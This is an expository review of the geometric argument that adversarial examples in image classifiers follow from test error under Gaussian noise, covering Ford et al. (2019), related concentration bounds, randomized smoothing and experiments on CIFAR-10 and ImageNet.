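# Adversarial Examples as a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise

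## Random noise and adversarial errors before 2019

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong and that lies very close to one it gets right. In the best-known cases, someone changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image-recognition network that had named the object correctly now labels it an ostrich. In 2019 Nicolas Ford, Justin Gilmer, Nicholas Carlini and Ekin Cubuk argued that this is unsurprising. The same networks make mistakes on images with random noise added, and a classifier that does so should be expected to have errors very close to clean images too. Their paper, hereafter Ford et al. (2019), answered a puzzle that had occupied researchers since 2013 and built on geometry that others had worked out in between.

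### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each is a list of n = 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier assigns a label to every point in that space, which divides the space into regions separated by surfaces called decision boundaries. A classifier's error set, E, contains all the inputs it labels wrongly. The adversarial distance of an image is the Euclidean distance from it to the nearest point of E.

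Gaussian noise of scale σ adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to each of an image's n values. The total change has a typical length of σ√n. With σ = 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, a CIFAR-10 image moves about 5.5 units, although a typical value shifts by only 0.1. The noise error rate, μ, is the probability that the classifier gets such a noisy copy wrong.

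Robustness therefore has two meanings. Corruption robustness is accuracy on randomly degraded images, such as noisy, blurred or foggy ones. Adversarial robustness is the share of inputs with no error within a stated distance, so one error within that distance is enough to exclude an input.

### The puzzle and its first explanations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and found a barely visible one for every image on every network they studied. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with σ = 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. At σ =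 0.3, two small networks classified about 95% of the noisy digits correctly, but adversarial changes about a fifth that size made them misclassify every digit.

The networks tolerated large random perturbations but failed on tiny ones chosen to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors sit in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling almost never hits. Yet one of these pockets lies near every image, much as a rational number lies near every real number. They did not propose a mechanism that would produce such pockets.

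Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to excessive linearity instead. A linear classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. No single value changes by more than ε, but the total effect grows with n. The fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to deep networks in one step, using the sign of the gradient in place of the sign of the weights. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it produced error rates of 99.9% on a shallow linear model and 89.4% on a deeper network. Goodfellow and colleagues also found long unbroken stretches of error further along the attack direction, which is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

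The dimension-counting step is flawed, however. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the sum for the clean image also grows with n, so the ratio of the two sums does not change. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier looked no fainter than before. Their explanation is that real images fill only a thin sheet of the whole space. A boundary can separate the classes well on that sheet and still lie almost parallel to it, because tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary does not reduce accuracy. In experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (a light penalty on complicated solutions) produced strong tilting and strong adversarial examples.

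Later evidence on the linear account is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks are markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one, and concluded that this falsifies the account. That conclusion may be premature, because a function made of many small linear pieces can still bend very little overall. In the account's favor, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient step produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights.

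### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

The mismatch between random noise and adversarial changes has a simple geometric explanation. Suppose an image lies at distance r from a flat decision boundary. The shortest way across is straight towards the boundary. A random direction in n dimensions is nearly perpendicular to that line, so only about 1/√n of any step goes towards the boundary, and random noise must be roughly r√n long to cross it. The factor √n is 55 for CIFAR-10 and around 400 for the larger photographs in ImageNet.

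Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for flat boundaries and for boundaries with small curvature. They measured the curvature of the boundary between two classes by finding, at each point, the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. For the result to cover purely random noise, the smallest of these balls must have a radius of at least 5n times r, which for CIFAR-10 is more than 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. The condition applies only to boundaries between the image's own class and other nearby classes, taken pair by pair, so sharp corners where two of these boundaries meet do not violate it.

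That condition is demanding and hard to check in thousands of dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of trained networks, which looked nearly straight except near the corners. They also tested the theory indirectly by searching random m-dimensional subspaces for the smallest change that causes an error, which the theory predicts has length r√(n/m). For four pairings of network and dataset, the measured averages stayed within 10% of the prediction down to m = n/100. The test did not cover purely random noise, where m = 1 and the theorem is loose. Even for a flat boundary, with the parameter that controls the chance of failure set at 0.05, the theorem only places the required length between about 0.3 and 33 times r√n, because an unlucky random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary.

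Still, a network can resist noise even when its decision boundary is very close to every image. The argument doesn't explain why the boundary is so close.

### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tied that closeness to the error rate in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title "Adversarial Spheres". They invented a dataset simple enough to analyze exactly. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point comes from.

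In 500 dimensions, they trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard iterative method that follows the classifier's gradient, adapted so that every step landed back on the sphere. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

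The theorem behind this holds for any classifier at all. If it gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reasoning goes in two steps:

- Among all error sets of a given size, the one that keeps the greatest average distance from the rest of the sphere is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off.
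- Any one coordinate of a random point on the sphere behaves like a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√n, so almost the whole sphere lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of its equator. A cap holding 1% of the surface therefore begins only about 2.33/√n from the equator, which is 0.10 when n = 500.

An error rate of one in ten million would raise the estimated limit only to about 0.23, so moving errors farther from the data requires very large gains in accuracy.

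Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models, using three architectures, five training-set sizes and four random starts, and estimated the distance to the nearest error at several points during training. The distances were always close to the theoretical best for the observed error rate, even though nothing forces a network to arrange its errors in a cap. This held for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters as much as for a small one. The estimates are somewhat noisy because PGD does not always find the nearest error, and a few networks measured slightly better than the optimum. The limit also disappears when the error rate is exactly zero. A simple network with squared activations reached zero error when given unlimited data, and then had no adversarial examples.

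On MNIST, however, the error rate alone does not force errors to be as close to the digits as they are. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3.

### Bounds for whole data distributions

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalised the sphere result to data distributions with concentration of measure, the tendency in many high-dimensional distributions for most points to lie close to any set of non-negligible probability. It showed that any classifier with a constant error rate on such a distribution, say 1%, is vulnerable almost everywhere, because expanding the error set by a small distance makes it cover half the probability,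 and expanding it once more makes it cover nearly all. The theorem applies to spheres, cubes, Gaussian distributions and many others. Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question of whether it applies to natural images to future work.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth function generates images from d Gaussian random numbers. If the function never stretches distances by more than a factor of L, and no class holds more than half the data, then a change of length 2L alters the classifier's answer for over 80% of images. A typical image has a length of about √d after rescaling, so the change is relatively small when d is large and L is not. The bound counts any change of answer, so it holds even if the classifier makes no errors on the original images. It would therefore apply to human vision too, and Fawzi and colleagues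 concluded that if people are robust to small changes, natural images do not come from a smooth generator with many dimensions.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked with pixel values between 0 and 1, so every image lies in an n-dimensional cube. They assumed that the density of each class never exceeds some number U. For a class whose region fills less than half the cube, the probability that an image is either already wrong or has an adversarial example within distance ε is at least 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε). If the images of a class are concentrated in a tiny part of the cube, U is huge and the bound is uninformative.

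*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* notes a separate limitation of all arguments from concentration, which explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why a single gradient step finds them.

### Are real images concentrated?

The obvious way to test this is to measure concentration on actual datasets. Researchers look for a set that contains, say, 5% of the images and has as few other images as possible within the attack distance. Any such set is a possible error set, so it shows how robust a classifier with 5% error could in principle be. In 2019 Mahloujifar and co-workers built their candidate sets from balls and boxes. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) used half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat cut, and chose the direction of the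 cut from the directions in which the images vary most.

The change lowered the estimated unavoidable share of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images from 18.1% to 6.3% when every pixel value could move by up to 8/255. That is only slightly above the 5% that were misclassified to begin with. On artificial Gaussian data, where the correct value is 84.13%, the method returned 84.18%. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability of existing classifiers on these benchmarks. Their attack limits the largest change to any one value, not the Euclidean length, and a good error set may exist without any training method being able to reach it. Still, their result seems to me hard to refute as a reply to the claim that image data make robustness impossible.

 

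*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all its probability sits in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the input dimension n grows. If the classes are also well enough separated, a robust classifier does exist.

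Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localisation on three image collections at several resolutions. They drew the tightest box they could around each class, aligned with its main directions of variation, and found that the volume shrank at least exponentially with n. Such small volumes make U so large that the cube bound falls below zero and is uninformative. One collection had only 300 original images per class, expanded to 30,000 with flips, crops and similar edits, so scarce data may account for some of the shrinkage.

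Attacks nevertheless got easier as resolution rose. Across 192 networks, with and without defences, the researchers recorded the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeed. For the most robust network at each resolution, this fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. Because the larger images have 39 times as many values, the total Euclidean length of the change rose by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6, but the length of the images themselves rose about sixfold. The errors therefore moved closer relative to the length of the image, and the concentration theorems cannot explain why. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks.

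Ford et al. (2019) applied the geometry to the Gaussian noise around a single image. That distribution is known exactly, so they did not need to know how images are distributed.

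## The geometric argument of 2019

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford et al., 2019) makes two arguments that are easy to confuse because they end in the same expression, −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The argument about clean images assumes a flat decision boundary. Only the claim about noisy images is a theorem, and it holds for any classifier.

Both arguments start from one correctly classified image, x₀, and the cloud of its noisy copies, and both require a rule for when a noisy copy counts as an error. Ford et al. (2019) assume that noise leaves the correct label unchanged, so a noisy photograph of a panda belongs to the error set E if the classifier labels it as anything else. This is uncontroversial for light noise, but under heavy enough noise nobody can tell what the picture shows, and then no answer is right or wrong. The geometry would still hold if E were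 instead defined as every point where the classifier's answer differs from its answer at x₀. The formulas would then describe changes of answer, and someone would still have to judge which changes are mistakes.

### Clean images and a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near x₀ is flat and everything beyond it is an error. This is the half-space model. Let d be the distance from x₀ to the boundary, and let u be a vector of length 1 that points straight at it. A noisy copy is x₀ + σz, where z is a list of n independent standard normal numbers. It lies beyond the boundary when its displacement along u exceeds d:

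σ(u · z) > d

The product u · z multiplies each entry of z by the matching entry of u and adds up the results. A weighted sum of independent standard normal numbers is itself normal, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights. Here those squares add up to 1, because u has length 1. So u · z is a single standard normal number, whatever n is and whichever way the boundary faces. The noise error rate is therefore

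μ = P(u · z > d/σ) = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The minus sign makes d positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half.

Ford et al. (2019) work through a case with CIFAR-10 dimensions. If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the image. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54, which is 24 times that distance. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, so the nearest error would be farther from the image than most of the noisy copies and would not be surprising. The extra dimensions make the noise much longer without bringing the image any closer to the boundary.

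In *The Robustness Problem*, a later set of slides, Gilmer gives an example on the scale of ImageNet photographs, in which a 1% error rate on random perturbations of length 79 implies an adversarial example at length 0.5. The slides describe an adversarial example as "the nearest error". A nearest error must exist if there are any errors, but explaining how near it is requires the formula.

The linear geometry was already known from the 2016 work of Fawzi and colleagues. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same √n scaling for Gaussian noise and linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. Ford et al. (2019) used the relation in reverse to infer the boundary's distance from errors in noise. Noise sometimes pushes an input across the boundary, and the measured rate at which this happens determines how close a flat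 boundary must be.

The formula is exact only when there is one boundary. A linear classifier with ten classes can have nine flat boundaries around an image, one for each wrong answer, with the noise errors spread over all of them. This changes the result little, because at least one boundary must account for at least a ninth of the errors. The nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ/9) away. In the CIFAR-10 example, this limit is 0.31, compared with 0.23 for a single boundary. With the 999 wrong classes of ImageNet and the same μ and σ, it would be 0.43.

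### How slowly the distance grows

Under the half-space model, a classifier must be extremely accurate in noise for its nearest error to be far away. The tail of the normal distribution shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2), so the distance d to the nearest error grows only about as fast as √(log(1/μ)), where μ is the error rate in noise.

| Noise error rate μ | d at σ = 0.1 | d at σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
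| 10% | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 1.40 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 1.85 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.48 | 2.85 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.60 | 3.60 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.79 | 4.76 |
| 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.83 | 5.00 |

Going from one error in a hundred to one in a billion, a ten-million-fold improvement, makes the distance about 2.6 times as large.

The last row matters because a distance of 5 is still small for an ImageNet photograph. For several distances, Ford et al. (2019) searched for the altered image that least resembled the original according to SSIM, a standard index of visual similarity. Even these images showed almost no visible change at distances below 5, so a person would expect a good classifier to classify them correctly. At σ = 0.6, reaching d = 5 requires an error rate of Φ(−8.33), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, or one error in 25 quadrillion noisy copies. Ford et al. (2019) state the requirement more loosely, as an error rate below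 10⁻¹⁵, but both rates are too low to verify by drawing random samples.

A classifier could also reach d = 5 with a 1% error rate if it kept that rate under much stronger noise. The formula gives σ = 2.15, more than twice the full range from black to maximum brightness. So little of the photograph would be left that it would be hard to defend the assumption that the label still applies.

### Noisy images and any classifier

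Ford et al. (2019) also ask how far the noisy copies themselves are from the nearest error. Here they need no assumption about the shape of E, because they can use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let x be a random noisy copy of x₀ and d(x, E) its distance to the nearest error. Then for every distance ε,

P[d(x, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

with equality when E is a half-space. Among all error sets with the same noise error rate, then, half-spaces have the fewest noisy copies near them.

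Sudakov and Tsirelson proved the inequality in 1974, and Borell proved it independently a year later. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* also cites an elementary proof from 1997 by Bobkov and co-workers. The inequality belongs to the same family as the problem of enclosing a given area with the shortest fence, whose solution is a circle. On the surface of a sphere, the best shape is a cap, as in the two-spheres experiment, and for a Gaussian distribution it is a half-space.

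Comparing a ball with a half-space illustrates the inequality. For the CIFAR-10 cloud at σ = 0.1, let E be a ball around x₀ that holds 1% of the noisy copies. Its radius is about 5.38, slightly less than the distance from x₀ to most of the copies. Expanding the ball by 0.23 in every direction raises its share to about 83%, while the same expansion raises a half-space's share from 1% to only 50%.

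The bound on the median distance follows in two steps. Let ε* be the distance within which exactly half the noisy copies have an error. The left side of the inequality is then one half, so Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε*/σ cannot be greater than zero, which is the point where Φ equals one half. Rearranging gives

ε* ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

This holds for any μ below one half. If at least half the copies are already wrong, the median distance is zero.

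With μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. At least 99% lie within 0.47, the distance at which the right side of the inequality reaches Φ(2.33). Both fractions include the 1% of copies that the classifier already gets wrong. The bounds hold for any classifier with a 1% error rate in this noise, whether it is a neural network, a nearest-neighbour classifier or a human observer.

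The accuracy requirements in the table can therefore be proved for any classifier when they are applied to noisy images. At σ = 0.6, the median noisy copy can be a distance of 5 from the classifier's errors only if its error rate in noise is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The 2018 bounds of Fawzi and colleagues and of *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* rest on the same inequality. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) groups Ford et al. with these arguments from test error. Ford et al. do not make the assumptions about natural images that the 2018 bounds needed, but their conclusion applies only to photographs with noise added.

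### From noisy images back to clean ones

The original puzzle was about clean images, and the inequality puts no useful limit on how far a clean image is from an error. It concerns noisy copies, almost none of which lie near the clean image x₀. At σ = 0.1, fewer than one CIFAR-10 copy in 100 trillion lands within a distance of 5 of x₀, so how the classifier labels that region has practically no effect on the probabilities in the theorem.

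A counterexample is easy to construct, although Ford et al. (2019) do not give one. Let the error set E be every point farther than about 5.71 from the clean image. It contains 1% of the noisy copies, so the noise error rate is unchanged. The copies are concentrated in a thin shell just inside that distance, and about half of them are within 0.17 of an error and 99% within 0.33, as the theorem requires. But the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, nearly 25 times the distance that the half-space formula gives. This is the greatest distance possible at a 1% noise error rate, because fewer than 1% of the noisy copies lie any farther out.

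A real classifier is unlikely to have a spherical boundary centred on one photograph, but a more plausible shape causes the same problem. If a classifier starts with the flat boundary at 0.23 and every error within a distance of 5 of the clean image is corrected, the nearest error moves from 0.23 to 5. Random noise almost never lands in the corrected region, so the error rate stays at 1% to more than ten decimal places. An experimenter testing noisy copies would therefore see no difference from the original half-space, and would have to search close to the clean image, for example with PGD, to detect the change.

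Extending the argument to clean images therefore depends on the actual shape of decision boundaries. Ford et al. (2019) searched for the nearest errors of trained networks and found that most of the distances were close to the half-space prediction. This is good evidence about those networks, but it does not rule out training methods that push errors away from clean images in particular.

### Randomized smoothing

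The same geometry can also turn accuracy in noise into a guarantee of robustness. Lecuyer and co-workers proposed a method with a weaker guarantee, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then proved the sharpest form of the result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method builds a new classifier from any existing one, called the base classifier. To label an image, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

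Suppose the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. The vote then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If all the remaining probability goes to the runner-up, as it must when there are only two classes, R simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, R is 0.23, the same as in the half-space example, because Φ⁻¹(0.99) = −Φ⁻¹(0.01).

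The proof for two classes bounds how quickly the leading answer's share of the noisy copies can fall as the image moves. Moving the image by a vector δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the base classifier errs where the moved cloud is densest relative to the old one. That ratio depends only on the position along δ, so the worst error set is a half-space facing the direction of the move. Even then, the leading answer keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of δ. This share stays above one half until |δ| reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). No larger radius follows from p_A alone, since the base classifier might have that half-space as its error set.

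Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show how the guarantee can fail when a system discards some noisy copies before voting. If it discards nine copies in ten, and 90% of the rest agree on a label, only 9% of all copies were both kept and given that label. The proof limits how fast this 9% can change as the image moves, but not the 90%, because the share of copies kept also changes. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, putting the label's share of the kept copies into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10.

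For the vote to be useful, the base classifier has to recognise noisy images, which ordinary training does not teach it. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained it on images with random noise added, a method called Gaussian data augmentation. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, their smoothed classifier was correct with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of test images. Each guarantee took 110 seconds to compute from 100,000 noisy copies, and it holds with 99.9% confidence, not certainty, because sampling can only estimate p_A. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, raised the figure at radius 0.5 to 74% by denoising each noisy copy with a network before classifying it and training the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. They tested 100 ImageNet images, so the estimate is uncertain by several percentage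 points.

The slow growth of Φ⁻¹ limits these certificates too. Even if every copy gets the same answer, guaranteeing a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies.

All these guarantees apply to the vote, not to the base classifier. The base classifier could mislabel x₀ itself, or a point 0.01 away from it, and still label 99% of the noisy copies correctly. The vote would then be correct and have its full guaranteed radius. Cohen and colleagues note that Ford et al. relate two kinds of robustness in one network, whereas smoothing uses a network's robustness to noise to create a different classifier. For a linear classifier with two classes, however, the vote agrees with the base classifier everywhere, and the guaranteed radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

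## Tests on trained networks

Ford et al. (2019) checked the half-space model on five trained image classifiers. Three were trained on CIFAR-10: one normally, one with Gaussian data augmentation, and one with adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training. The other two were trained on ImageNet, one normally and one with Gaussian data augmentation. They did not test an adversarially trained ImageNet model because nobody had yet released a robust one.

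### Distances from clean images

For each test image, Ford et al. found the noise scale σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the decision boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ from the image. They plotted the distance against σ, using medians over groups of 50 images, and most points lay close to the line expected for a flat boundary. A network's errors in noise therefore predicted fairly well how near its adversarial examples would be.

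As on the spheres, PGD may have missed closer errors. The search also stopped at a distance of 1, which the formula predicts at σ = 0.43, so it could not test the formula on images that tolerate stronger noise.

The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line, with errors farther from clean images than its performance in noise implied. Adversarial training affected the distance more than Gaussian augmentation did, but affected σ less. One would expect this if adversarial training removes errors close to clean images, where random noise almost never lands. PGD may also have overestimated the distances more on the adversarially trained network than on the others.

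Ford et al. also drew two-dimensional slices through image space, each containing a clean image, an error from random noise and an error from PGD. One slice starts from a photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A PGD search aimed at the same label found one at 0.189, and the boundary in the slice looked straight. When PGD could end at any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If that boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it. Ford et al. report only the share labelled "miniature poodle", so the example doesn't show whether the formula fails for the nearer boundary.

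A CIFAR-10 image provides a cleaner test. The network misclassified about 1.7% of the image's noisy copies at σ = 0.05. If the boundary were flat, that error rate would put it 0.11 from the image, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford et al. then averaged a large number of the misclassified copies, which cancelled most of the noise. The average was 0.33 from the clean image, compared with a typical noise length of 2.77, and the network still misclassified it. This is consistent with the errors forming a half-space, because the average of points beyond a flat boundary is also beyond it. If the errors had formed a shell around the clean image, their average would have fallen inside the shell and been classified correctly.

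Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, tested how well flat boundaries predict the effect of noise. They replaced each network near an image with a linear approximation, which has one flat boundary for every wrong class, and calculated how often noise should leave the network's classification unchanged. They then compared this with the frequency measured over 10,000 noisy copies of the image. On a CIFAR-10 network, the approximation was accurate for light noise (small σ) and became less accurate as σ grew. It stayed accurate over a wider range of σ for networks trained to have small gradients, a method closely related to Gaussian augmentation.

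### Distances from noisy images

For noisy images, the isoperimetric inequality sets an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. The nearest error would be much closer than this limit if the network's errors were scattered through the noise in many small pockets.

Ford et al. took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy and recorded the median distance to an error. On all five networks, these distances were already close to the limit, so rearranging the errors could not move them much farther from the noisy images. A much larger distance would require fewer errors in noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 mostly reduced these errors. It raised the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, and the distance from noisy images to errors rose with it.

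### Training against noise and against attacks

If errors in noise and adversarial examples lie in the same error regions, training against one should reduce the other. To test this more broadly, Ford et al. used CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of CIFAR-10 test images degraded in many ways, each at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in percent. Gaussian augmentation used a new σ for each image, drawn between zero and the maximum shown. The overall accuracy excludes Gaussian noise.

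| Degradation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian, σ up to 0.1 | Gaussian, σ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 84.6 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 81.2 |
| Severest contrast loss | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Severest fog | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy by more than 23 points on images with shot noise, which is grain like that in a photograph taken in poor light, although the network had never trained on random noise. Gaussian augmentation made the networks moderately more robust to small adversarial changes, but less so than adversarial training did. Both results support the link between noise and adversarial examples. The drops in accuracy on contrast and fog show that the link does not extend to every kind of degradation.

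Networks trained on noisy images still misclassify many noisy test images. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. For about 40% of test images, a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1 misclassified at least 0.1% of the noisy copies. Under the half-space model, each of those images has an error within a distance of about 0.31.

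The robustness that networks gain from training on noise can be narrow. An ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise. It was only 10% accurate on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as compressed JPEG files, even though people can barely see the difference.

### Why fog and contrast got worse

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, including Gilmer and Cubuk, offered an explanation for the losses on fog and contrast in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies carrying gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies carrying fine detail. Natural images are mostly low-frequency, whereas Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies. Both kinds of robust training therefore encourage a network to ignore fine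 detail and rely on the broad patterns, which fog and contrast loss alter.

Several experiments support this. When Yin and colleagues added a single wave pattern of length 4 to CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The networks trained with Gaussian augmentation or adversarial training made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest. In a more direct test, the researchers trained a network that received only the low frequencies of each image. It was less accurate than the ordinary network in fog (82% versus 90%) and under contrast loss (69% versus 82%), but more accurate on blurred images (89% versus 73%).

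Frequency does not fully explain the results. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. This should have helped if frequency were all that mattered, but accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which contain little of a natural image, but needs the low ones.

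Training can make a network more robust to noise without causing these losses. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a training method that applies a varied mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast operations. It raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86%. Accuracy improved on noise, fog and reduced contrast, and was slightly lower than with ordinary training only on pixelation.

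### Random perturbations that rarely cause errors

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) provides the strongest evidence against a close practical link. It concludes that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples and that training on such noise does little to remove them.

The researchers split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems and trained a small network on each. To attack an image, they computed the gradient once, tried 256 evenly spaced steps in that direction, up to a length of 5, and recorded the shortest that changed the network's answer. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the attack's length. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so almost every perturbation was nearly as long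 as the radius. An image counted as flipped if any of the 2,000 perturbations changed the answer.

Across nine of the problems, the median share of correctly classified test images that were vulnerable to attack was about 90%. Random perturbations up to 5 times the attack's length changed the classification of only 2.6% of those images, and perturbations up to 10 times its length changed 40.6%. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94% and 97% of images for two standard networks, but random perturbations up to 10 times as long changed the classification of only 2.5% and 1.4% of them.

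These results look incompatible with those of Ford et al., but a calculation that neither paper makes removes most of the conflict. Under the half-space model, noise whose typical length is k times the adversarial distance causes an error with probability Φ(−√n/k). For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072, this gives:

| Noise length relative to adversarial distance | Noise error rate |
|---|---|
| 24 times | 1% |
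| 10 times | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 times | 7 × 10⁻²⁹ |

Ford et al. increased the noise until it caused a 1% error rate. Under this model, that noise is 24 times as long as the adversarial distance. Sutton and colleagues stopped at noise 10 times as long as their attack, where the model predicts almost no errors. They sampled from a ball instead of a Gaussian distribution, but this changes these tiny error rates too little to matter.

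The difference in scaling also explains why dimension plays opposite roles in the two papers. With a fixed σ, the error rate from a flat boundary at a fixed distance does not depend on n. Sutton and colleagues proved that if the noise is instead a fixed multiple of the adversarial distance, the error rate falls exponentially with n. They also constructed an artificial dataset whose typical point gets closer to the boundary as n grows. On that dataset, the chance that noise of fixed length causes an error does not fall to zero.

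One large discrepancy remains. By this calculation, 2,000 random perturbations at 10 times the adversarial distance should flip about 0.003% of images, but Sutton and colleagues observed 40.6%. Either their attack missed errors closer to the images, or the boundaries are not flat.

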